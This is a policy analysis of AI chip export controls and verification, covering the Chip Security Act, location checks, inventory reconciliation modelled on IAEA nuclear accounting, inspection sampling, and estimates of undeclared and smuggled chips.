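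By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The final text was not public as of 4 December. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the inventory option has survived, but a news summary is weak evidence of legal wording.

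Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure is likely to pass if it stays in the bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Ping-based location verification is precise enough to identify the country in most places, but it would not be precise enough if the approved destination were a particular building.

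### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the statement from a report in MIT Technology Review. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in private. He summed up their response to technical safeguards as "yeah, of course we can do this".

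Foster's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that his bill is workable. He also said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. But his account fits Nvidia's later behaviour, since the company now tells customers they can use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are. "Untested" was a fairer description in March, before Nvidia had made the service generally available. Even now, serving cooperative customers is a much easier test than catching holders who try to deceive the service.

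The committee text partly addresses the objection that this is infeasible. It requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and it accepts audits as an alternative. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, adds that the audit option protects data centres with no outside network connection, which could not respond to a ping. These provisions make the law easier to comply with but may also weaken it, because a company could argue that a good method was not yet feasible at enactment and then offer a much less demanding one.

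Nvidia has publicly objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing here means disabling or limiting a chip outside a permitted area.) The clause does not ban such mechanisms. The worry has some basis, because IAPS's 2024 report suggested that regulators might one day disable chips whose location they could not verify. However, locating a chip by timing its reply does not itself require any power to switch it off.

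Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale and would reveal little about how anyone used them. The first point is weaker against occasional pings, which need only a modest network of servers. The second is right, because a chip in Singapore replies to pings just as quickly whether it serves an American company or a customer with ties to China.

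Foreign buyers may also trust American chips less if the chips have to report where they are. CSIS raises this concern, and Beijing has denounced the wider set of bills as a threat to global supply chains. The loss of trust would probably depend on what information the law makes the chips reveal. Reporting only the country, to a server that the buyer knows about, seems a small concession for access to the best accelerators, particularly if the alternative is a ban on sales to the buyer's country.

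### What site visits have established

Inspections have a great advantage over timing because an inspector can see the rack. But little public evidence shows how often visits to chip buyers have found anything wrong. Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and that existing methods detect diversion. Those methods also include tips, intelligence and trade data, so the cases do not show how much the visits contributed.

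A software vendor can bill a customer for any unlicensed copies it finds in an audit, whereas Nvidia may lose a customer and attract an investigation into its own sales if it checks a site after delivery and finds chips missing. Nvidia still has strong reasons to find smuggling before the government does, but its reports would be more credible if an outside auditor repeated some of the visits.

Doubts about a buyer can last a long time, as they have with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told them he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but that recent media reports had raised further questions and Nvidia was still investigating. The statement does not mention any site visits to Megaspeed or their findings. The allegations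 remain unproven. If every chip Nvidia sold to Megaspeed had recently been inspected, the results should have answered much of the question, so the continuing investigation suggests that Nvidia has no such results.

Huang was less doubtful about smuggling in general. He told the committee he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. This admission is significant because Nvidia already checks its sales for compliance, visits its customers and runs the best-known monitoring service for accelerators.

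A US indictment of March 2026 concerns about $2.5 billion of servers. At $34,000 per chip, the price of an H100 in 2022, that would buy about 74,000 chips, or roughly 9,000 eight-chip servers. The real number would be lower, since a server costs more than its chips. The Heritage Foundation cites $2.5 billion in smuggled sales as evidence that current enforcement is inadequate. An indictment is only an accusation, but if thousands of servers did leave their declared destinations, a careful and timely count at those destinations should have revealed it.

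Even a perfect count of chips would not address the senators' concern about remote use. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An inspector at one of those data centres could find every chip at its registered location without detecting this use.

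The best inspection for checking location would probably combine a visit with attestation. An inspector could arrive without notice, bringing the registry's list and a verifier that the holder had never handled, and connect the verifier directly to a server. If the inspector first cut the server off from outside networks, any chip that signed a new challenge would have to be in the building. This would avoid relying on coarse timing or weak printed labels, but it would be slow at a site with 10,000 chips, so the inspector would have to decide how many to test.

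## Matching declared chips against chips found

The number of chips an inspector should test depends on what the registry's keeper already knows about them. If discovery has accounted for nearly every declared chip, the inspector can concentrate on the rest. To check this, the keeper has to match the declared inventory against the chips found. The process is much like matching a company's software to its licences, except that the keeper must explain every missing chip as well as every extra one.

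### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. The registry lists 100,000 chips for one cloud provider, and discovery finds 97,400 across its sites. When the keeper compares the two lists by identifier, 96,900 chips appear on both. That leaves 3,100 missing devices and 500 unregistered devices.

Most of these discrepancies have ordinary explanations. The provider's maintenance log lists 1,900 of the missing chips as switched off or under repair, and shipping records show another 700 in transit between its sites. Of the unregistered chips, 420 are installed replacements that nobody has entered in the registry yet.

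| | Missing | Unregistered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any explanation | 3,100 | 500 |
| Switched off or under repair | −1,900 | |
| In transit | −700 | |
| Replacements not yet entered | | −420 |
| **Unexplained** | **500** | **80** |

A keeper who compared only the totals might miss the 580 unexplained cases. The totals differ by 2,600, which is exactly the number of absent chips the records account for, but only because the 500 unregistered chips offset the 500 that nobody can find.

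Clerical errors may explain all 500 missing chips and all 80 unregistered ones. But if the missing chips are new models and the unregistered ones are several years old, someone may have replaced new chips with old ones.

### The stock balance

Warehouses have long used a simple equation to check their books:

difference = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose the last full count found 92,000 chips at the provider, and the registry has since recorded 12,000 arrivals and 4,000 departures. The provider should now have 100,000 chips. Discovery found 97,400, which is 2,600 fewer than expected.

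The keeper can then count the 420 replacements as arrivals, which brings total arrivals to 12,420. The 2,600 chips that are switched off, under repair or in transit still belong to the provider's stock, so the closing figure rises to 100,000. The difference is now 92,000 + 12,420 − 4,000 − 100,000 = 420. This is the 500 unexplained missing chips minus the 80 unexplained extra ones, so even a correct balance understates the number of cases to investigate. The balance is still a useful check on the records of arrivals and departures, but it can't replace matching by identifier.

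The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the same equation and calls the result "material unaccounted for" (IAEA, 2022). At a plant that handles uranium powder or dissolved plutonium, the IAEA expects the result to differ from zero even if the operator is honest, because no one can measure such material perfectly.

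The expected error can be large. The IAEA gives a standard deviation of 1% for the difference between recorded and measured plutonium at a reprocessing plant, a figure that dates from the 1970s. If the plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, the standard deviation would be 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a nuclear weapon, so the records and the measured stock could easily differ by ten weapons' worth even if the operator was honest.

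Chips are more like finished fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count one by one. For such items, the IAEA says material unaccounted for should be zero and any other result needs investigation. A tolerance of 1%, reasonable for a reprocessing plant, would let the provider in the example lose 1,000 chips without explanation. Nuclear inspectors also have to consider that someone may have taken a little material from each of many containers, which isn't a concern with chips because removing part of a chip would stop it working.

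Counting numbered objects is much easier than weighing material, but missing items can still be concealed. A plant operator can hide a theft within the expected measurement error, and a chip holder could hide a sale by listing the sold chips as broken. The inventory keeper therefore needs to know how many broken chips to expect.

### How many chips an honest provider has out of action

*InfiniteHBD* (2025), a paper on data-centre networks, includes a 160-day record of faults in a working cluster of 2,880 GPUs. On average, 3.83% of its eight-chip servers were faulty, and for 1% of the time the share was above 7.22%. At the average rate, a provider with 100,000 chips would have about 3,830 unresponsive chips if every faulty server were switched off, or about 490 if only the faulty chips stopped responding. The lower figure assumes, as the paper does, that chips fail independently.

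Other clusters do better. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, an American supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 500 chips in a stock of 100,000 would be out of action. The invented provider's 1,900 is between these figures, so a keeper could not call it suspicious without knowing how that provider handles faults.

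Chips that are out of service may still answer the keeper's challenge. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta ran two clusters with 24,000 GPUs. Software checked each server every five minutes, and a server that failed a check got no new work until it passed every check. If such a server had power and a network connection, its healthy chips could presumably still sign a reply. The keeper should therefore ask providers to report both whether a chip can answer and whether it is doing useful work.

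A chip can also disappear from discovery without leaving its slot. Engineers say a GPU has "fallen off the bus" when its server loses contact with it, and Cui and colleagues note that someone then has to reset the chip or restart the server. In one case on Delta, a different fault that also required a restart kept a server out of use for 23 hours. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) reports that one server lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. In a registry, this would look much like somebody repeatedly borrowing the chip. A history of each server would help the registry's keeper recognise a known fault, although a holder could also use a known fault to excuse a missing chip.

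### Failures and replacements

Published failure rates are usually much higher than replacement rates, because most count interruptions to a training run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight chips per server, that rate would mean about 29 interruptions a day for 100,000 chips. Their estimate for a job of that size is higher, at one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

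Few of these interruptions would change the registry. Hardware caused 78% of them, but that includes cables, network switches and storage drives. Faults in the GPUs' memory caused about 23% and faults in their computing circuits about 7%. Even a fault in the chip itself may not require replacing it. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%.

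Annual failure rates for chips are a better guide, though still imperfect. During 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, GPU faults caused 148 disruptions and GPU memory caused another 72. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates this to an annual failure rate of about 9%. CNAS's estimate for the older A100 was 5%. If every failure led to a replacement, a provider with 100,000 chips would replace 5,000 to 9,000 a year at these rates, or 14 to 25 a day.

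At the lower rate, the 420 replacements that the hypothetical provider has not entered in the registry are about one month's worth. The provider could cut that number to fewer than 100 by updating the registry every week.

Some fleets may need much more repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. These rates seem to cover hardware in general, not just accelerators, so the keeper could not use them directly to predict how many chips will leave a site.

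Permanent retirement seems to be much rarer than repair. On his website, Sean Goedecke relays a claim by the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Technicians may still have replaced individual chips in those servers. But if the claim is right, a provider that reported scrapping thousands of two-year-old chips would need to explain why.

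Operators often have the necessary records already. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs whose operators built a system to detect faults, take servers out of use and track their return. Repairs range from restarting software to handing the server to the vendor, and every repaired server must pass a test of at least two hours before it goes back into use. The keeper could use a log like this to see when and why each chip was absent.

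But the holder writes that log, so the keeper needs other evidence for at least some entries. If a chip has gone back to its maker, the maker should have a receipt. The keeper could also use a simulator such as *AIReSim* (2026), which models failures, recovery and the number of spares in large AI clusters, to estimate how many chips should be out of use. If a provider reported three times the expected number of broken chips, the keeper would have reason to check those chips first.

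The count should also include spares. Cui and colleagues projected that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with failures. A provider that needed 100,000 working chips would therefore need 5,000 to 20,000 extra chips, and any still in boxes could not answer a challenge. An inspector could count the boxes once and seal the storeroom, as nuclear inspectors do with material that operators rarely need. If the seal were intact at the next visit, the inspector would not have to open every box.

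### Sampling

An inspector who cannot check every chip can still learn a good deal from a random sample. Suppose a share *f* of the declared chips is absent. One random check finds a chip in place with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all find chips in place with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one absent chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.5% are missing, as with the provider's 500 unexplained chips, the inspector needs 598 checks for the same chance. The number hardly depends on the size of the site, so 598 checks are about as effective for a million chips as for 100,000.

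At a small site, fewer checks are enough, because the inspector never tests the same chip twice. The IAEA uses a formula that allows for this:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of absent items the inspector wants to be able to detect, and β is the accepted chance of finding none of them. For 1,000 chips with ten absent, a 95% chance of detection requires 259 checks rather than 299. The IAEA's usual "high" detection level is 90%, which would reduce the 598 checks to 460.

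A clean sample does not prove that every chip is present. A holder who had sold 100 of the 100,000 chips would have about a 55% chance of passing an inspection with 598 checks. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s to go unregistered, and by the IAEA's formula, an inspector would need about 17,000 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 16 chips from 100,000. It would be easier to challenge every chip electronically and visit the ones that did not respond.

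Sampling works best after reconciliation. If the inspector drew 598 chips from the provider's full list, about 19 would be missing, and the records would already explain all but three of them. Missing chips would be normal, and the inspector would have to spend time on explanations for all of them.

The keeper should instead divide the list into groups and sample each one separately. An inspector's time is best spent on the chips with the least convincing evidence. Suppose the provider has sold 100 chips but listed them among the 1,900 reported as switched off or under repair. Sampling the whole list would take nearly 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100, while sampling only the 1,900 would take 56.

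An inspector cannot find unregistered chips by sampling from the registry. To find them, the inspector needs a second sample, drawn from rack positions on the building's floor plan, and a search of storerooms and repair benches. Neither sample covers a building that the provider never declared.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses each chip at random. If the inspector instead checks 598 chips in a hall suggested by the provider's staff, the result may show only that no chips are missing from that hall. An inspector could also check 600 chips by opening 75 randomly chosen servers with eight chips each. But if the provider had sold 0.5% of its servers whole, this check would have only about a 31% chance of finding a gap, because the number of independent draws matters more than the number of chips.

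Advance notice of an inspection gives a holder time to bring chips back, and a week is long enough to bring a lorry-load of accelerators from a neighbouring country. The IAEA normally gives at least a week's notice of routine inspections, or 24 hours at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, although it can carry out some without warning.

For some nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA combines random visits at short notice with "mailbox declarations". The operator regularly sends details of its stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, before it knows whether an inspector is coming. A chip provider could do the same each morning with a list of chips that were switched off, under repair or in transit. This would prevent the provider from waiting to see which chips an inspector chose and then falsely claiming that the missing ones were under repair.

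Substitution is harder to rule out. The IAEA warns that an operator could replace missing fuel assemblies with dummies. Attestation prevents the equivalent substitution for working chips that support it, but a broken chip may be unable to sign anything. A holder could put copied labels on worthless chips and fill a repair shelf with them. For the 1,900 chips in the example, an inspector could switch on those that still work and have the makers identify a sample of the rest. If an inspector recognised a substitute only 80% of the time, the number of checks would have to rise from 598 to 748.

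A holder with several sites could also lend chips from one site to another before each visit. The IAEA counters this by inspecting related sites at the same time or within a short period. Attestation would expose borrowed chips that can sign, but borrowing could still go undetected for older chips and those awaiting repair. The keeper should therefore count the chips at all of a holder's sites as of the same hour and list every shipment then in transit.

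Those shipments need a separate check. The IAEA matches each recorded departure of nuclear material to an arrival elsewhere and sends governments the results twice a year. Chip shipments take less than six months, so a registry's checks would need to be much more frequent. If any of the 700 chips in transit had not arrived within, say, two weeks, the registry's keeper could move them to the unexplained group.

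An accurate count soon goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart suggest that after inspectors count the chips at a site, they should set up security cameras to make sure that none leave. The cameras would only need to show whether someone was taking hardware out of the building, not what the chips were computing. But they would have to cover every exit, and a provider that replaces chips every day would have a legitimate reason to take hardware out.

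### Deciding what to do about a difference

The provider in the example has 580 unexplained cases, but it would be unfair to accuse it of 580 offences. The IAEA separates a discrepancy, such as records that disagree with what an inspector saw, from an anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion. An unresolved discrepancy can lead to the conclusion that material is missing. A chip registry could use similar grades, for example:

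| Grade | When it applies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine change | Someone other than the holder has confirmed the explanation | Correct the entry |
| Query | Only the holder's records support the explanation, or the holder still has time to give one | Ask for evidence and check a sample |
| Discrepancy | The time limit has passed, or the evidence was wrong | Visit at short notice and test more chips |
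| Anomaly | The discrepancies form a pattern, or the holder has refused access or tampered with equipment | Refer the case to investigators |

Under this scheme, a broken chip would count as a routine change if there was a receipt from its maker, and as a query if it appeared only in the provider's log. All 580 unexplained cases would also start as queries, and the provider might have two weeks to answer them. Many of the missing chips might reappear in that time without a site visit, since resetting a chip or restarting a server often restores contact.

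The pattern of the remaining cases would matter more than their number. If 500 missing chips were scattered among thousands of servers of different ages, poor record-keeping would be a plausible cause. If they had filled about 60 neighbouring servers from one recent delivery, theft or diversion would be much more likely, and the keeper should not wait two weeks to act.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss the later stages in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. When evidence is ambiguous, they propose first requesting clarification, then investigating the particular site or organisation, perhaps with a higher rate of random sampling. If that did not settle the matter, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

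Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter anyone from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. That would make sense for a holder whose chips kept disappearing without explanation, but it seems harsh for a university with a badly kept spreadsheet. A registry would therefore probably need to fine late or careless reporting separately from diversion.

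### False alarms

In nuclear accounting, a false alarm means concluding that material is missing when nobody has diverted any. The IAEA typically keeps the probability of a false alarm at about 1% per test, which may still be too high to justify an accusation. If a registry ran independent monthly tests on an honest provider, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the provider would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

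False alarms would also have different causes. At a reprocessing plant they come largely from measurement error, which statisticians can estimate. At a data centre they would come from late paperwork, broken network links and mistyped serial numbers, and these problems tend to occur together. If a network fault makes a whole hall miss its check, the keeper should investigate it as one event rather than as hundreds of independent signs of theft.

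Data-centre operators already have to decide how many false alarms to accept. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a GPU failure prediction system that ran for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Its designers accepted that it would miss some failures in order to keep false alarms low, because each alarm meant moving work to other machines, running tests and sometimes inspecting the hardware.

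That choice suits an operator, who will find out about a missed fault when the chip breaks, but a keeper may never find out about a missed smuggling case. A keeper would do better to accept many false alarms at the query stage, where the provider can answer each one with an email and perhaps a photograph of a label, and to require much stronger evidence before calling anything an anomaly.

The keeper should not reduce false alarms by ignoring small differences. If the keeper let each provider lose 25 chips a month without explanation, a provider that knew the rule could sell 1,500 in five years. The IAEA adds up unexplained differences over successive periods because someone could divert nuclear material a little at a time. With numbered chips, the keeper can also leave each unexplained entry open indefinitely. If one of those chips answers a challenge three years later from another country,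 the keeper will know who last declared it.

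## Finding chips and data centres that were never declared

Sampling the declared inventory will not find a chip that nobody registered. A registry's keeper can leave the entry for a missing chip open for years, but an unregistered chip has no entry. To check that a declaration is complete, the keeper needs evidence from other sources, such as factory records, customs data or satellite images.

### Undeclared chips and undeclared sites

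A holder can leave some chips at a declared site out of its declaration, or leave out an entire site. The first problem resembles shadow IT, where employees install programs or subscribe to online services without telling the IT department. The department can find much of this software because it controls the network and can ask the finance department what staff have bought on company cards. An inspector at a declared data centre can similarly walk through the halls with a floor plan, trace the network cables, and ask about any power and cooling capacity beyond what the declared chips need.

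An undeclared site has no good counterpart in IT asset management (ITAM), where discovery starts from a known organisation with known offices and network addresses. A company's discovery tool will not scan a warehouse rented under another name, and the company rarely needs it to. Whoever runs a chip registry may have to look for a building without knowing its owner or even its country.

An AI chip can't be copied outside a factory, so the number of chips made, minus the number destroyed, is the most that anyone could be hiding. This limit is a large advantage over software, where a publisher's sales records put no upper limit on the copies in use because a technician can copy a program in seconds.

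### Sales, memory and packaging records

The makers' production records would be the best source for that total, but outsiders have to estimate it, usually by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI lists about $102 billion of computing revenue for Nvidia in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That would be 4.1 million chips at an average price of $25,000, or 3.4 million at $30,000. Epoch AI can narrow this range because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments.

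Estimates for other makers are looser. For Huawei's 2025 output, You and colleagues found figures ranging from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. For Amazon, they estimated the total from two campuses that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which they judged to be roughly half of it. That is a sensible way to estimate sales, but using the result to check whether Amazon had declared all its data centres would be circular.

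Suppliers' records offer a separate check on chipmakers' reports. Leading accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which usually come from a different company. If a chip model uses eight stacks and memory companies have delivered 8.4 million for it, there are enough for 1.05 million chips. A maker that reports only a million chips has to account for the other 400,000 stacks. They may be in storage, or the packaging plant may have ruined them, but they could also be in 50,000 unregistered chips.

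Packaging capacity can serve the same purpose, though estimates based on it have been rough. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. The current estimate from You et al. is about 2 million. A regulator that can demand delivery records should produce more accurate estimates than a bank working from planned allocations, but a maker with an undisclosed stockpile of memory could still evade the check.

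### A supply balance

The stock equation for a single holder also works for the whole world:

undeclared chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared

No registry exists to supply the last term, so this trial calculation uses published estimates of chip ownership in place of declarations. The figures below are in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI reports ownership by computing power. The total is rounded from Epoch AI's published shares, and the figure for China is inferred from Epoch AI's report on smuggling.

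| End of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|
| Delivered worldwide | 20.0 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (71%) | −14.2 |
| China, legal imports and domestic chips | −1.2 |
| China, smuggled chips (median estimate) | −0.7 |
| xAI | −0.7 |
| **Everyone else** | **3.2** |

Most of the 3.2 million presumably belongs to smaller cloud companies, universities and governments. Some was probably still with server builders, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip once its maker has delivered it to the immediate customer. The figure could also include an undeclared cluster, but the calculation could not distinguish it from a university's, so the 3.2 million is not an estimate of hidden chips.

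The balance is also much too imprecise to reveal a hidden site, because accidental errors in public data can be about as large as the largest data centre. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. That is more than the median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China, and nearly as much as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre by computing power, at 1.1 million.

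A registry could do far better if makers registered every chip's identifier at the factory. Its keeper could then list each chip that no holder had declared, along with the chip's first buyer. The remaining errors would come mainly from false disposal reports, ghost chips and makers outside the system.

Some of this is already possible for a single buyer. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. An ITAM team would call the difference of 50,000 an unreconciled balance. Those chips may have been in storage or awaiting installation, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but investigators knew from it which company to ask and roughly how many chips to ask about.

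### Customs records

Trade normally leaves one record in the exporting country and another in the importing country. Comparing them is a form of reconciliation, and neither record depends on the final holder. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, at about the price in the largest smuggling indictment, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

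The gap could have other causes. Importing countries often record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the next destination they know of, so a server that travelled openly through Hong Kong could appear in one set of figures and not the other. Smugglers who mislabel goods at both ends also leave no gap. Trade categories are broad as well. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from about $400 million in March 2024 to $1.9 billion in March 2025. Those figures do not separate AI servers from other computers, or machines for Malaysian data centres from machines on their way to China.

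Individual shipping and purchase documents are more specific but cover far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy only a few hundred recent chips. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. It says these findings are almost certainly an underestimate, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

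### Electricity and satellite images

Running chips need power and cooling, so a site's power capacity can help an inspector estimate how many chips it could hold. For many servers, Epoch AI assumes that a site needs about 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt of rated accelerator power. At 1,000 watts per chip, a site with 100 megawatts of IT capacity could run about 57,000 chips. If the holder had declared only 40,000, an inspector would have reason to look for the other 17,000, though many operators build capacity before they have the chips to fill it.

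Metered consumption is harder to interpret, because AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. A site with 40,000 declared chips running at 80% would use about as much power as one with 53,000 chips running at 60%, so 13,000 undeclared chips could go unnoticed. Electricity records may reveal an undeclared site as an unusually large customer, but such a customer could also be a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, and a site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records.

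Satellite images can help to distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI looks for the combination of rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers knew from news reports only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and their analysis suggests that 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

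In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites missing from the database may therefore hold between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing power.

Those results come from searches for companies that mostly weren't hiding. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from announcements, news reports, permits or other databases before it buys a close-up image, and a secret project would try to avoid all of these. Cooling equipment is also not always visible. Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI also says that sites below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to find and could together hold a significant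 amount of computing power.

Coverage is weaker in China, where fewer permits and company statements are public. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound for this reason. Large Chinese sites can still be found, however. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2. A satellite search is more likely to miss a small site with unfamiliar cooling than a very large one with rows of fans.

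### Insiders and intelligence

People who install or maintain chips may know about a site that has not been found in satellite images. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create a similar scheme for chip export violations. Such a scheme needs no new hardware, so it would also cover chips already in use.

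Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A smuggling ring that hires drivers, brokers and technicians has many people who might take a reward. But a government can staff an undeclared site with people it trusts, threaten their families, and keep them away from foreign officials.

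National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources or break into computers without the cooperation of whoever holds the chips. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its evidence, which makes its accusation hard for other countries to assess. A short-notice inspection prompted by a secret tip can produce evidence that everyone can examine. The United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year under their last nuclear arms treaty.

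AI models may provide another lead. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported in November that researchers had found traces of restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could show which kind of chip a developer had used, but probably not where the chip was. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips abroad without breaking American export rules, so the same trace could come from a smuggled chip in Shenzhen or a registered one in Johor.

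### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The best-developed estimates of undeclared chips concern smuggling into China. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source, which is probably Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk is a less likely source because its figure of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to only 378,000 chips.

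Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method started with indictments and press investigations alleging that about 157,000 chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for more than 80% of them. Epoch AI lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

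The other method estimates the number of chips on sale within China. It multiplies the number of sellers (an estimated 38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells a year (possibly about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the diversion evidence because the indictments contain specific quantities.

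CNAS (2025) developed the seller-based approach in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers described their stock, they had an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. This implied that roughly 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, although CNAS warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025.

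| Median estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years (90% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips: CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
| Chips: Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents: CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents: Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

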